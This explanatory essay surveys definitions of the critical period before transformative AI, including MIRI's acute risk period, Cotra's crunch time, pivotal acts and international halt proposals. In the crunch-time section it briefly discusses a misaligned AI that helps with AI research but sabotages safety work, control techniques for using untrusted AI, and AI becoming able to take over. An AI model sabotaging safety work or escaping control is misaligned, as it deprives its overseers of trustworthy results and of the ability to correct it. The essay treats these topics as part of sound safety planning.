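# The critical period before transformative AI: definitions, key capabilities and signs that it has begun

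## What a definition of the critical period must specify

The critical period is any stretch of time around the arrival of transformative AI during which, in someone's view, people's choices matter unusually much. The idea is common among people who plan for advanced AI, such as safety researchers and the foundations that fund them. They call it crunch time, the acute risk period or the point of no return, among other names, and two people who use the same name can have quite different dates in mind. Some of that disagreement is about the future of AI, but much of it is only about what the words mean and can be resolved without forecasting.

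### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers took the term to mean something much smaller, so he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the Black Death and the two world wars look small beside the industrial revolution. An AI that made every office worker a fifth more productive would be a huge commercial success but would not qualify as transformative.

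Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Cash machines took over one task from bank tellers, who moved on to others. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) asks the reader to imagine a cash machine that also runs the bank's computer systems, contributes to its strategy and advises its customers, and that could do equivalent work for a laboratory or a newspaper.

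Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. According to Qureshi, some of what a superintelligence did might be as far beyond people as calculus is beyond chimpanzees.

In automated AI research, AI systems do all or nearly all of the work of designing, building and testing better AI systems. Companies automate this work gradually. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

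An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps speeding up. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). In a present-day version, the AI systems that do a company's research find a way to run the same models at half the cost. The company can then run twice as many of them, and the larger team finds the next saving sooner. Automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will keep speeding up. If each new idea is sufficiently harder to find than the last, the feedback weakens, and Ord allows for cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

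Takeoff is the rise from one stated level of AI capability to a much higher one. Researchers disagree about its speed and measure it between different points. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures from AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks to AI that could perform all of them. Someone who measured from 50% would find a faster takeoff in the same events.

### Why planners want a critical period

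Some protective work takes years, so people have to begin it long before they need it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024, gave the example of stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. This requires factories and warehouses, and an AI good enough to help design a dangerous virus may be of little use in building either. When little time is left, she thinks, planners should turn to work that produces results quickly. The same reasoning applies to careers. As Kokotajlo observes in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a plan that takes a decade to produce results is a poor bet if by then it is too late to change anything.

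Funders face the opposite problem, because they can spend money too early. When Cotra spoke, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to human salaries, and she thought that within a few years AI might do the work better than most of those grantees. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a foundation might therefore keep billions of dollars in reserve and spend them very fast on AI labour when the period begins. If it acts on a false sign, it could waste $10 billion. If it waits too long, computing may have become much more expensive, or the company with the best model may have stopped selling access. Cotra's partial remedy is to own chips, or shares in chipmakers like Nvidia, so that the reserve grows when computing prices rise.

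A company deciding when to slow down can pause for about as long as its lead over its rivals without falling behind, but *Slowing AI* points out that it can use that lead only once. That is a reason to save the pause for when it would help most. This is probably later, when stronger AI can help with safety research and researchers can see what kind of system they have to make safe, though how much more a later pause helps depends on the goal. Slowing by law is different, because a policy that slows everyone now may well make a similar policy easier to pass later. Cotra would like the transition from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI, which she thinks could take about a year by default, to take ten years or longer. She would prefer slow, continuous progress to stopping and restarting. Both approaches require someone to notice that the transition has begun.

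An alarm has the same requirement, and it has to convince many people at once. Cotra compares it to the alarm over COVID, which required a society-wide conversation. Chan and colleagues add that progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in. To do that, they would first have to decide what the evidence is supposed to show.

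Wiblin objected to Cotra that if AI can help with safety, people should use it as soon as it can, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. She largely agreed, and said that nobody should wait for crunch time to start. She singled out crunch time because the time left might then be very short, and because AI that is good at AI research could be used to develop the skills other AI systems still lacked.

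### Five things to settle

To be useful for decisions like these, a definition must specify what starts and ends the period, whether to measure it in calendar time or in levels of capability, whose choices count, and what is at stake. An invented timeline shows how much each of these matters. Its dates are there to make the example concrete and are not a forecast.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2030 | AI automates most AI research at one leading company: its systems do nearly all of the work, while people set the goals and approve the largest experiments. |
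| July 2030 | The company finishes a much stronger model and uses it only internally. |
| January 2031 | The public notices, after leaked documents show how fast the company's research is moving. |
| September 2031 | Superintelligence arrives. |
| May 2040 | Governments complete a system of inspection under which nobody can any longer build an AI that could destroy the world. |

If the period opens when AGI arrives, its start date depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. The commentator Dean Ball held that Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition, which would mean the period opened about four years before the first event in the table. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. *A Definition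 of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured by the kinds of cognitive tests people take, which could easily give another date.

People now use "AGI" so loosely that they can hold beliefs about it that do not fit together. Cotra sat on a panel where about seven of ten members expected AI to be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, and eight of ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the coming decade. When she pressed them, some retreated to the view that AGI more or less exists already. She now prefers a milestone that is harder to weaken: a population of AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots it depends on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In the invented timeline, that milestone might come well after September 2031.

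Defining the start of the critical period by economic effects can place it later still. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* cites a definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable, and argues that growth figures are an overrated guide. Here they would be a very late guide, because the national accounts for 2031 would appear after superintelligence had arrived.

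The closing condition can change the length even more. Given the same events in the table, a period that opens in March 2030 lasts eighteen months if it closes with superintelligence, but ten years and two months if it closes only when nobody can destroy the world with AI.

If governments stepped in when the public noticed and held AI at its January 2031 level for five years, superintelligence would arrive in September 2036, and the eighteen months would become six and a half years. The period would still cover the same range of capability. This is why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, can define a period by what AI can do and then ask how long people could stay in it. The period could also be shorter. Cotra thinks that in an intelligence explosion, the progress she would otherwise expect over ten to thirty years might take a year or two, or even six months. In that case,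 “three years before superintelligence” in a plan could refer to a time when AI is hardly better than today's.

In the table, different people also have different amounts of time. Staff at the company know in March 2030 that the pace has changed, eighteen months before superintelligence. A foundation that has saved money for AI labour can buy the best available only until July 2030, so it has four months. A legislature that first hears of the change in January 2031 has eight months. The delay before outsiders find out is realistic. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use such systems internally first and could automate much of their research without anyone outside seeing it. It is less certain that the foundation would lose access to the best models. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close together when the period starts, which would push them to keep selling their models, but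 she is much less sure about what happens after that. Kokotajlo writes about the influence that “we AI risk reducers” will lose, so his date applies to that group, and a finance minister would have to work out a separate one.

A definition of the critical period must specify what is at stake, because that determines which months deserve attention. Someone who fears losing control of AI will watch the months before September 2031. Chan and colleagues also worry that a company or a state could use AI to escape the checks on its power. That danger may be greatest from July 2030 to January 2031, when the company has the stronger model and the public does not know. A labour ministry would look further ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives it a 25% chance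 of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. If AI can first do 90% of those jobs in 2031, the ministry's critical period could run to the end of the 2030s and beyond, unless superintelligence greatly speeds up its own adoption.

### The main definitions

Four definitions recur in writing on the subject, and each has a different use. The acute risk period, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), runs from when someone could destroy the world with AGI until no one can, so it measures how long the world is in danger. Crunch time, as Cotra mainly uses the phrase, is the time from automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence, and a funder would use it to decide how fast to spend. The useful window, which Carlsmith calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", is the range of capability in which AI can greatly help with safety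 but cannot yet disempower humanity, and it helps in deciding at what level of capability to hold development back. Kokotajlo's point of no return is the time after which a given group can no longer do much to reduce AI risk, and a member of that group would use it to judge whether a plan will take effect soon enough.

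## The acute risk period

In a December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote about the acute risk period, the time during which someone could destroy the world with AGI. MIRI's staff explained how they saw the world's situation by working backward from the outcome they wanted, asking what would most likely bring about each step, until they reached something people could do that year. The acute risk period appears partway along this chain, as an obstacle between the present and a good future.

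### Working backwards from a good future

The chain ends with a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say with confidence what such a future would look like, and that rushing to decide would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to improve its judgement and learn to align fully autonomous AGI, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend.

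The acute risk that AGI will kill everyone within a few decades has to end before people can use a stable period well, because until then they would be making irreversible decisions in a hurry. MIRI expected that ending this risk would take some new technology, and that the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have an AGI develop it. This AGI would carry out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks rather than run the world on its own judgement.

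MIRI called the system it had in mind "minimal aligned AGI". Some readers took this to mean AGI with a bare minimum of alignment, so Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them, saying that "minimal" describes the capabilities. On this reading, developers should work as hard as they can on safety and give the system no more ability than the job requires, since each extra ability makes alignment harder.

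Building such a system would require a project with trustworthy leadership, tight security and enough of a lead over its rivals to spend a long time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand in detail how their AI solved problems, so they would have to choose a kind of AI that people can understand. MIRI focused its own research on that choice. MIRI believed no existing project met all its conditions. It presented the chain as the most plausible history of a world in which things had gone well, not as a forecast.

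In 2022 Bensinger defined the acute risk period more exactly as the time when someone might destroy the world as soon as they work out how to build AGI, or as soon as hardware reaches the required level. In his account, the stable period begins once nobody can destroy the world with AGI and ends once humanity knows how to make the long-term future go well. Solving alignment on paper therefore does not end the acute risk period, because someone still has to build an aligned system and use it.

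Bensinger likened the stable period to the "long reflection" proposed by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, a time in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. He thought the periods they suggested were far too long in calendar time. He expected the reflection to take only a few years if people could run emulations of human minds at high speed.

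### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects that once developers can build AGI and scale it to dangerous levels, there will be at best three months to two years in which only a very few actors have it. Those few could agree not to scale it further. Later there would be too many actors for such restraint to hold, and one careless group would be enough to destroy the world.

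On this view, one of the first groups to build AGI must use it to do something that prevents later groups from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. He thinks it requires AGI because he knows of no such act that people could carry out today. He also thinks that every act powerful enough is politically unacceptable, so in public he gives an example that he says he does not intend to carry out, to show how much power the act would take. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out such an act if the chance of it killing over a billion people were below 50%.

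Anyone who could stop the whole world from building AGI could also do much else, and would in effect be a world government. Bensinger agreed that this carries serious risks and moral hazards, whether a company, a state or an international body holds the power. He thought those risks were better than extinction, and said he had heard no plausible plan that avoided dealing with the spread of AGI in some way. The strength of his argument depends on how likely extinction would be otherwise, and people who study AI risk disagree widely about that.

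Carlsmith disagrees that a single act must provide enough safety. He argues that even if disaster is the default, enough safety could come from a very large number of actions by many people and AI systems, none of them decisive, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". AI could help to secure software, watch for rogue AI systems, speed up vaccine development and make international commitments easier to verify. Carlsmith quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that searching for single pivotal acts produces unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do.

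MIRI can reply that the acute risk period ends only when no one can destroy the world. A thousand improvements might make the world much safer and still leave one group able to destroy it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by members of MIRI's technical governance team, adds that AI may enable weapons that are cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before defenders had secured everything. And if Yudkowsky is right about the timing, all these improvements would have to take effect within two years.

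This reply works well against measures that make an attack harder to carry out, but less well against measures that limit who can build AGI, such as tracking chips, inspecting data centres and controlling exports. Thousands of officials and engineers would share that work, and if they did it thoroughly, they could meet MIRI's condition for ending the acute risk period without a single decisive act. The two sides would then disagree mostly about how much time there is and whether AI can safely help before someone has solved alignment.

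### The time of perils

The idea that humanity must get through one dangerous stretch is older than MIRI's scheme. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations that become able to destroy themselves. Some limit what they do and pass safely through the "time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) said humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) dates the start of the period to the first atomic test, in July 1945. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the following century, including a one in ten chance from unaligned AI. He expected the period to last no more than a few centuries, because humanity would either bring such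 risks under control or fail to survive them.

The time of perils includes every danger of this kind, while the acute risk period concerns only AGI. A world that had made AGI safe would have left the acute risk period but might still face nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The distinction matters for the philosopher David Thorstad's argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), which questions whether reducing existential risk now is as valuable as many philosophers think.

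Thorstad begins with people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value because the future could be so long. Suppose the risk is *r* in every century, and each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the expected value of all future centuries is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, or as much as four centuries, which is far from astronomical.

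If people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk *r* and leave later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected future after it. The gain is therefore *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whether the risk was 1% or 20%. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Assuming that life improves by a fixed amount each century increases the gain only a little. At 20% risk, the gain is then at most five times the value of the first century.

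Reducing this century's risk has astronomical value only if risk soon falls and stays very low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of survival and assuming every century is equally good.

| Risk in later centuries | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 0.1 centuries |
| Falls to 1% from the next century | 2 centuries |
| Falls to 0.01% from the next century | 200 centuries |
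| Falls to 0.01%, but only after twenty centuries at 20% | About 3 centuries |

Finally, Thorstad argues that there is little reason to expect such a fall in risk. He considers whether humanity will grow wiser, whether richer societies will spend more on safety, and whether people will settle other planets. Space settlements would help against an asteroid but much less against misaligned AI, the danger that many people who think the risk is high fear most.

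AI may itself supply the missing reason for risk to fall. In MIRI's chain, someone ends the danger from AGI, people use the stable period to learn to align more powerful systems, and those systems could then help prevent other catastrophes. But the first step alone would not reduce risk to the level in the third row of the table. If nuclear weapons and pandemics still carried a 1% risk per century after the acute risk period had closed, the cut would be worth two centuries.

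A defender of astronomical value does not have to be sure that risk will fall so far. Someone who gave a 5% chance to the third row and a 95% chance to the first would still value the cut at about ten centuries. But nearly all of that value comes from the 5% chance, so people who distrust arguments from small chances of enormous gains will not be persuaded.

We may not need to consider the far future at all when making decisions about the next decade. Scher and colleagues point out that society already strictly regulates nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% risk of extinction and would kill far fewer people. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Thorstad's arithmetic affects whether the far future should make this risk outweigh every other cause, but it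 doesn't weaken the case based on people alive today.

### From building AGI to halting it

MIRI no longer expects an AGI project to end the acute risk period. According to Nate Soares, who was running the organisation, the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed by December 2020. MIRI's staff spent the next two years looking for other plans. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) made its main objective an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until recently, it had placed more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, because a halt would be so hard to agree and enforce.

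MIRI said it made the change because its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time had declined, and because in 2023 the public and policymakers had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI's strength was research, and that for the next one to three years it would achieve more by influencing AI companies and scientific opinion than by hoping for substantial regulation.

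Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to think that people should not attempt to solve alignment with their current cognitive ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence and suggests that alignment could take several generations of researchers. As a first step, it asks governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and deciding in advance who can order a shutdown.

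In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), MIRI's governance researchers compared several courses the world might take and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except an off switch followed by a halt. One rejected course is to try to build advanced AI and use it to gain unilateral control over AI development everywhere. This is uncomfortably close to the 2017 picture of a single project that ends the danger with its own AGI.

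The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues followed in November. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Most of this is routine work by inspectors, customs officers and intelligence agencies, so MIRI's present route looks much like Carlsmith's thousand cuts, except that the measures all depend on one agreement.

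Scher and colleagues thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it then, but said the political will did not exist. They wanted the halt to come before AI could automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. That automation is now well under way at Anthropic, as the figures from Chan and colleagues show, which makes the plan harder to carry out. Political support for slowing AI development has grown, however. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), from June, repeats that only a halt avoids unacceptable risk, and by the autumn MIRI could cite calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees.

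MIRI (2025) now describes its aim as raising the alarm and helping governments stop the race. Its definition of the acute risk period has not changed, although MIRI wrote it on the assumption that an AGI would end the period.

### AGI that nobody has built

Suppose that in January 2029 several companies own enough chips to train an AGI that could destroy the world. Every method they would need has been published, and training would take six months. Nobody has yet combined the methods or knows that they would work.

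If "could destroy the world" means already having a system that could do so, the acute risk period has not begun. Bensinger's wording allows an earlier start, since a world one insight away from disaster is arguably already at risk. MIRI's later usage requires the earlier start. In its 2024 update, MIRI hoped for a huge international project to end the acute risk period, and the agreement it wanted would stop smarter-than-human AI before anyone built it. The period could end that way only if it began before such AI existed, so "could destroy the world" has to include being able to build AGI.

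The definition needs a limit, because people have in some sense been able to build AGI eventually ever since the computer was invented. In a workable version, the period is open when some actor could build and use a world-destroying AGI within, say, a year, with resources it already has. The companies in the example meet that test in January 2029.

The drawback is that no visible event marks that date, so a planner who accepts the definition can only estimate the probability that the period has begun. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, some of MIRI's staff found it more plausible that world-destroying AGI would require few or no new algorithms. MIRI concludes in *The Problem* that a wait-and-see policy is probably not survivable.

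### A halt that fails after twenty years

Suppose that governments halt AI development in January 2032, before anyone builds AGI, and that the halt collapses in 2052. Whether the acute risk period ended in 2032 depends on what "no one can" means. Under the draft agreement, existing chips would keep running in monitored data centres. The American or Chinese government could expel the inspectors and start training, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might succeed before others could react. If "no one can" is taken literally, the period did not end in 2032, because someone could still destroy the world throughout the halt.

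A more useful reading is that no one can finish an AGI before others stop them. On this reading, the period ended in 2032 if the inspectors were good enough. A second acute risk period began as soon as some actor could finish an AGI faster than others could detect and stop it, perhaps years before the treaty publicly collapsed. If a secret laboratory could do this in 2049, the second period began then, even though the treaty was still in force.

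This reading also lets inspectors measure how long a violator would need compared with how long they would need to respond. Better algorithms shorten the violator's time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after just over four years, an unmonitored run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could match what a run of 10<sup>24</sup> could do when the halt began. Over twenty years the requirement would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion, and inspectors would have to consider violations on home computers long before then.

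That is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of its past rate, each threefold reduction in the computation required would take ten years instead of one, and the total reduction over twenty years would be only ninefold. At half the past rate, it would be 59,000-fold. A single breakthrough could also make the requirement fall faster than these figures suggest. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone produced about two years' worth of progress.

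Twenty years would still help, and Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to continue development. But if alignment takes generations, the halt in this example fails before the problem is solved. Suspicion alone might end it, since leaders who believed that a rival was secretly building superintelligence would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build their own.

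How reliable a halt must be depends on its purpose. A halt with a 2% chance of failing each year has about a two-in-three chance of lasting twenty years, which might be long enough for much safety research, but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the stable period had to last a century and depended on the halt alone, a 99% chance of lasting that long would require a yearly failure rate of about 0.01%.

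## Crunch time

The acute risk period can begin without any visible event, but crunch time, as Ajeya Cotra mainly uses the phrase, begins when AI takes over the work of people inside an AI company, which they can measure. She gave her fullest account of it in an interview with 80,000 Hours on 20 October 2025, when she was a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. She had moved to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, by the time the interview was published on 17 February 2026.

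### Cotra's definition

In Cotra's account, crunch time begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading AI company, and perhaps at its rivals, so that they progress much faster than when people did most of the work. It ends with superintelligence that nobody can control and that could easily take over the world. AI may not be very dangerous when the period begins, but she worries about how soon it could become so.

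Cotra usually puts the gap at about 12 months if nobody deliberately slows down, though she also mentions 6 and 18 months. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises her view as "perhaps a year or less", but at one point she speaks of windows of one, two or even six years. She offers no calculation for these figures, so 12 months is a rough guess, and a good plan would still work if the period lasted only eight.

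If a definition requires AI to do "almost" all AI R&D, the exact share matters a lot. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 99% automation as its milestone, and most of its simulations reach it by the early to mid-2030s. The last 1% matters because the work left to people can delay the rest. If each stage of a project has to wait for the one before, and people still need as long as ever for their share, then automating 90% of the work makes the project at most ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it at most a hundred times faster, even if AI does its part instantly. Cotra similarly thinks there is a limit to how fast research can go as long as people do most of the management, approval and review.

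Counting tasks can also mislead. Suppose AI does 99% of a company's research tasks and people only choose which models to build. If AI cannot make that choice, dismissing the people would stop the company's progress. A stricter test would call research fully automated only if the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by less than, say, 25%. The figure is arbitrary, but any similar threshold would be very demanding, since no major industry has ever been able to produce anything without people. The company in the invented timeline meets Cotra's condition in March 2030, when AI does nearly all the research, but it might well fail the stricter test because people still set the goals and approve the largest experiments.

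When Cotra discusses whether companies will keep selling their best models, she uses a looser definition, in which crunch time begins when AI is just starting to automate a lot of AI research. The 26% share of Anthropic's research that Chan and colleagues report may count as "a lot", but it is far from "almost fully". Whether crunch time has begun could therefore depend on which of the two definitions from the same interview is used.

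AI could also take over the research without making it much faster, for instance if every experiment had to wait for the same scarce chips. Cotra cares about automation mainly because she expects it to speed up research, so it makes more sense to say that crunch time starts when progress accelerates than when AI takes over the research.

The closing condition has a similar problem, because "uncontrollable", taken literally, means crunch time would never end if safety research succeeded. A better reading is that the period ends when AI is so capable that people could not stop it if it turned against them, whether or not it ever does. Even a superintelligence that loyally served people would then end the period. On this reading, the end of crunch time is a deadline for having good grounds to trust AI, because people could not correct a mistake afterwards.

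### What has to be true for the idea to help

Cotra's plan for crunch time is to move as much AI labour as possible from building stronger AI to protecting people from it. She told 80,000 Hours that this makes sense only if AI becomes a great help to safety research before it becomes uncontrollable or creates unacceptable risk. The plan also assumes that people can notice crunch time approaching and that it will last at least six months or a year, even if nobody takes drastic steps to slow it down.

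If AI becomes uncontrollable before it is very useful, money saved to spend on AI labour will not buy useful work in time. Humans would have to do the safety research themselves, mostly before crunch time, and any slowdown would also have to begin earlier.

The result is much the same if AI is capable but untrustworthy. A misaligned system might willingly help with further AI research but sabotage safety work. Cotra hopes the public would hear of this and governments would respond by slowing development, but she calls even that a bad world, because people would have to manage without AI's help. She does not think such sabotage is the most likely way for the plan to fail, and she is fairly optimistic about control techniques, which are methods for getting useful work out of an AI without having to trust it.

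However, checking all of the AI's work slows it down, and people who stop checking give it the power to take over. Suppose an AI does in an hour what would take a researcher ten days, but the researcher then needs eight days to check the result. The AI has made the researcher only about a quarter more productive. Whether AI is useful enough for Cotra's plan therefore depends on both what it can do and how quickly people can check its work.

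If people cannot see crunch time coming, plans that depend on recognising it will start late or never. Organisations can instead change gradually, on a schedule. Cotra wants AI companies to raise the share of their internal computing that goes to safety as their models improve, because large companies are bad at sudden changes. Foundations are bad at them too. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee's grant proposal might pass through two to four layers of managers, and nobody would want a junior employee deciding to spend a billion dollars. A foundation that expects crunch time in six years could check each year whether its spending on AI labour is growing fast enough to be a large part of its budget by then. This works tolerably well even if the foundation never recognises that crunch time has begun.

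A late alarm is more likely than no alarm, but it can still leave much less time to act. If the period lasts twelve months, and outsiders take three months to notice it and a foundation takes another three to decide, then half the period will have passed before the foundation spends anything.

The plan also fails if AI passes some threshold of general ability and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks. Cotra thinks people would probably not notice before it was too late. She associates this kind of sudden jump with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone who expects such a jump has to finish every protective measure beforehand, and would understandably prefer to halt AI development well before research is automated.

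Even several months may be too short for work that has to happen in sequence. AI might quickly draft an agreement between the United States and China and work out how to enforce it, but officials would still have to meet, negotiate and ratify it. Research can be sequential too. Cotra describes theoretical problems in which each insight depends on the one before, so a hundred AI systems working in parallel mostly wait for one of them to find the next step. If a problem needs four such insights and each takes six weeks however many systems work on it, the solution takes 24 weeks, which is nearly all of a six-month crunch time.

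### Why the period starts with automated research

Cotra ties crunch time to the automation of AI research because it may leave people only a year to act. Her plan relies on AI being useful, but she doesn't define the period by usefulness in general, since people could use a helpful AI tool for decades without running out of time.

Automated researchers could also fill the gaps in what AI can do. The first ones might be superb at programming but mediocre at biodefence or moral philosophy. A company could then direct them to train a specialist AI in either field and give it suitable tools. If human researchers did this work, it might cost more than the specialist was worth. Cotra expects using automated researchers this way to work in most cases but not all, since AI might be brilliant at a narrow kind of AI research and at nothing else.

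She concedes that crunch time "isn't 100% a special thing". It is when she predicts many tasks that were hard to automate will become easier to automate, but some will do so sooner. For example, she thought that if AI became very good at mathematical research, as it since has, a funder should consider moving its technical grants towards more mathematical work without waiting for crunch time.

A planner therefore has to decide separately when to start using AI for safety work and when to stop taking on projects that take years. Only the second decision depends on crunch time, and the right time to start using AI will differ from field to field. Foundations may find even that first decision hard, because AI could be excellent at mathematics while still making bad mistakes in choosing grants. Their staff would then be doing their own jobs much as before, with no first-hand sense that it was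 time to spend a great deal on AI elsewhere.

### Taking ten years instead of one

Cotra wants to stretch the passage from about one year to ten, or even twenty, though not necessarily through a complete pause. She expects that, by default, nearly all AI labour would go into making AI better and producing more of it. Companies and governments could choose any smaller share, down to none in a complete pause.

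If AI progress were simply proportional to the AI labour devoted to it, cutting that labour to 10% would make a year's progress take ten years. But progress also depends on chips, and each improvement makes the remaining labour more productive, so the same cut might stretch that year to much less than ten. Cotra's main fear is that companies will hardly cut this labour at all. A company whose AI does the work of 100,000 very able people might assign the equivalent of 100 of them to safety. On the same crude assumption that progress is proportional to labour, that would lengthen a one-year crunch time by about nine hours.

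Cotra's preference for gradual progress over a long pause makes sense if researchers need time with each new generation of models. If ten generations lay between automated research and uncontrollable superintelligence, and governments paused for nine years before companies went through all ten in one year, researchers would have about five weeks with each. Steady progress over ten years would give them a year with each. Researchers could learn a lot about existing models during the pause, but they could not test models that did not exist yet. Cotra also thinks it may often be worth going slightly further before stopping, especially if developers steer their AI towards protective skills. They might then have systems much better at biodefence that people could still control. In the summary by 80,000 Hours, people would use each stage to prepare for the next.

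Gradual progress has its own danger, because nobody knows which generation of AI will be the first that people cannot control. Scher and colleagues would stop well before that point, partly for this reason. A speed limit is also harder to enforce than a halt, because inspectors need to measure how fast capability is rising as well as find out whether anyone is training a stronger model. Cotra's approach is better only if researchers can tell from one generation how dangerous the next is likely to be.

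A successful slowdown would largely end the crunch and reverse some of the advice that goes with it. If ten years were left, building a vaccine factory or training a new group of doctoral students would again be worthwhile.

### Two other meanings

In an early-2025 update of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, crunch time runs from society's "wake-up" to AI until AI can do all the work in the economy. Wake-up is when investors and other powerful actors realise that AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. The model assumes this happens when AI could do about 6% of the economy's tasks and 20% of AI research tasks. This crunch time lasts two to three years with the updated inputs and four years with Davidson's original ones.

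This period ends when AI is able to fully automate the economy, which could happen while most people still have jobs. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson says that AI can readily automate a share of tasks once it is good enough to do them and there is enough computing power to run a replacement for every person who does them now. Both conditions can be met before employers replace anyone.

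This crunch time ends roughly where Cotra's begins. In the updated model, AI can do all AI research slightly before it can do everything else. Capability grows more in the two years around full automation than in the previous decade, and about three-quarters of that growth comes in the second year, after crunch time has ended. The model's crunch time therefore covers the years in which governments and investors react to AI, but leaves out most of the rapid progress to superintelligence that Cotra worries about.

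One person's forecasts of the period's length can differ depending on the endpoints chosen. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave a chance of about 50% that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in less than three years, and about 25% that this would take less than a year. When he counted only the tasks in AI research, the chances fell to about 30% and about 10%. He expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, he expects it to be able to do more than 20% of AI research and to be speeding up its own development already, so it takes less time to become able to do the rest.

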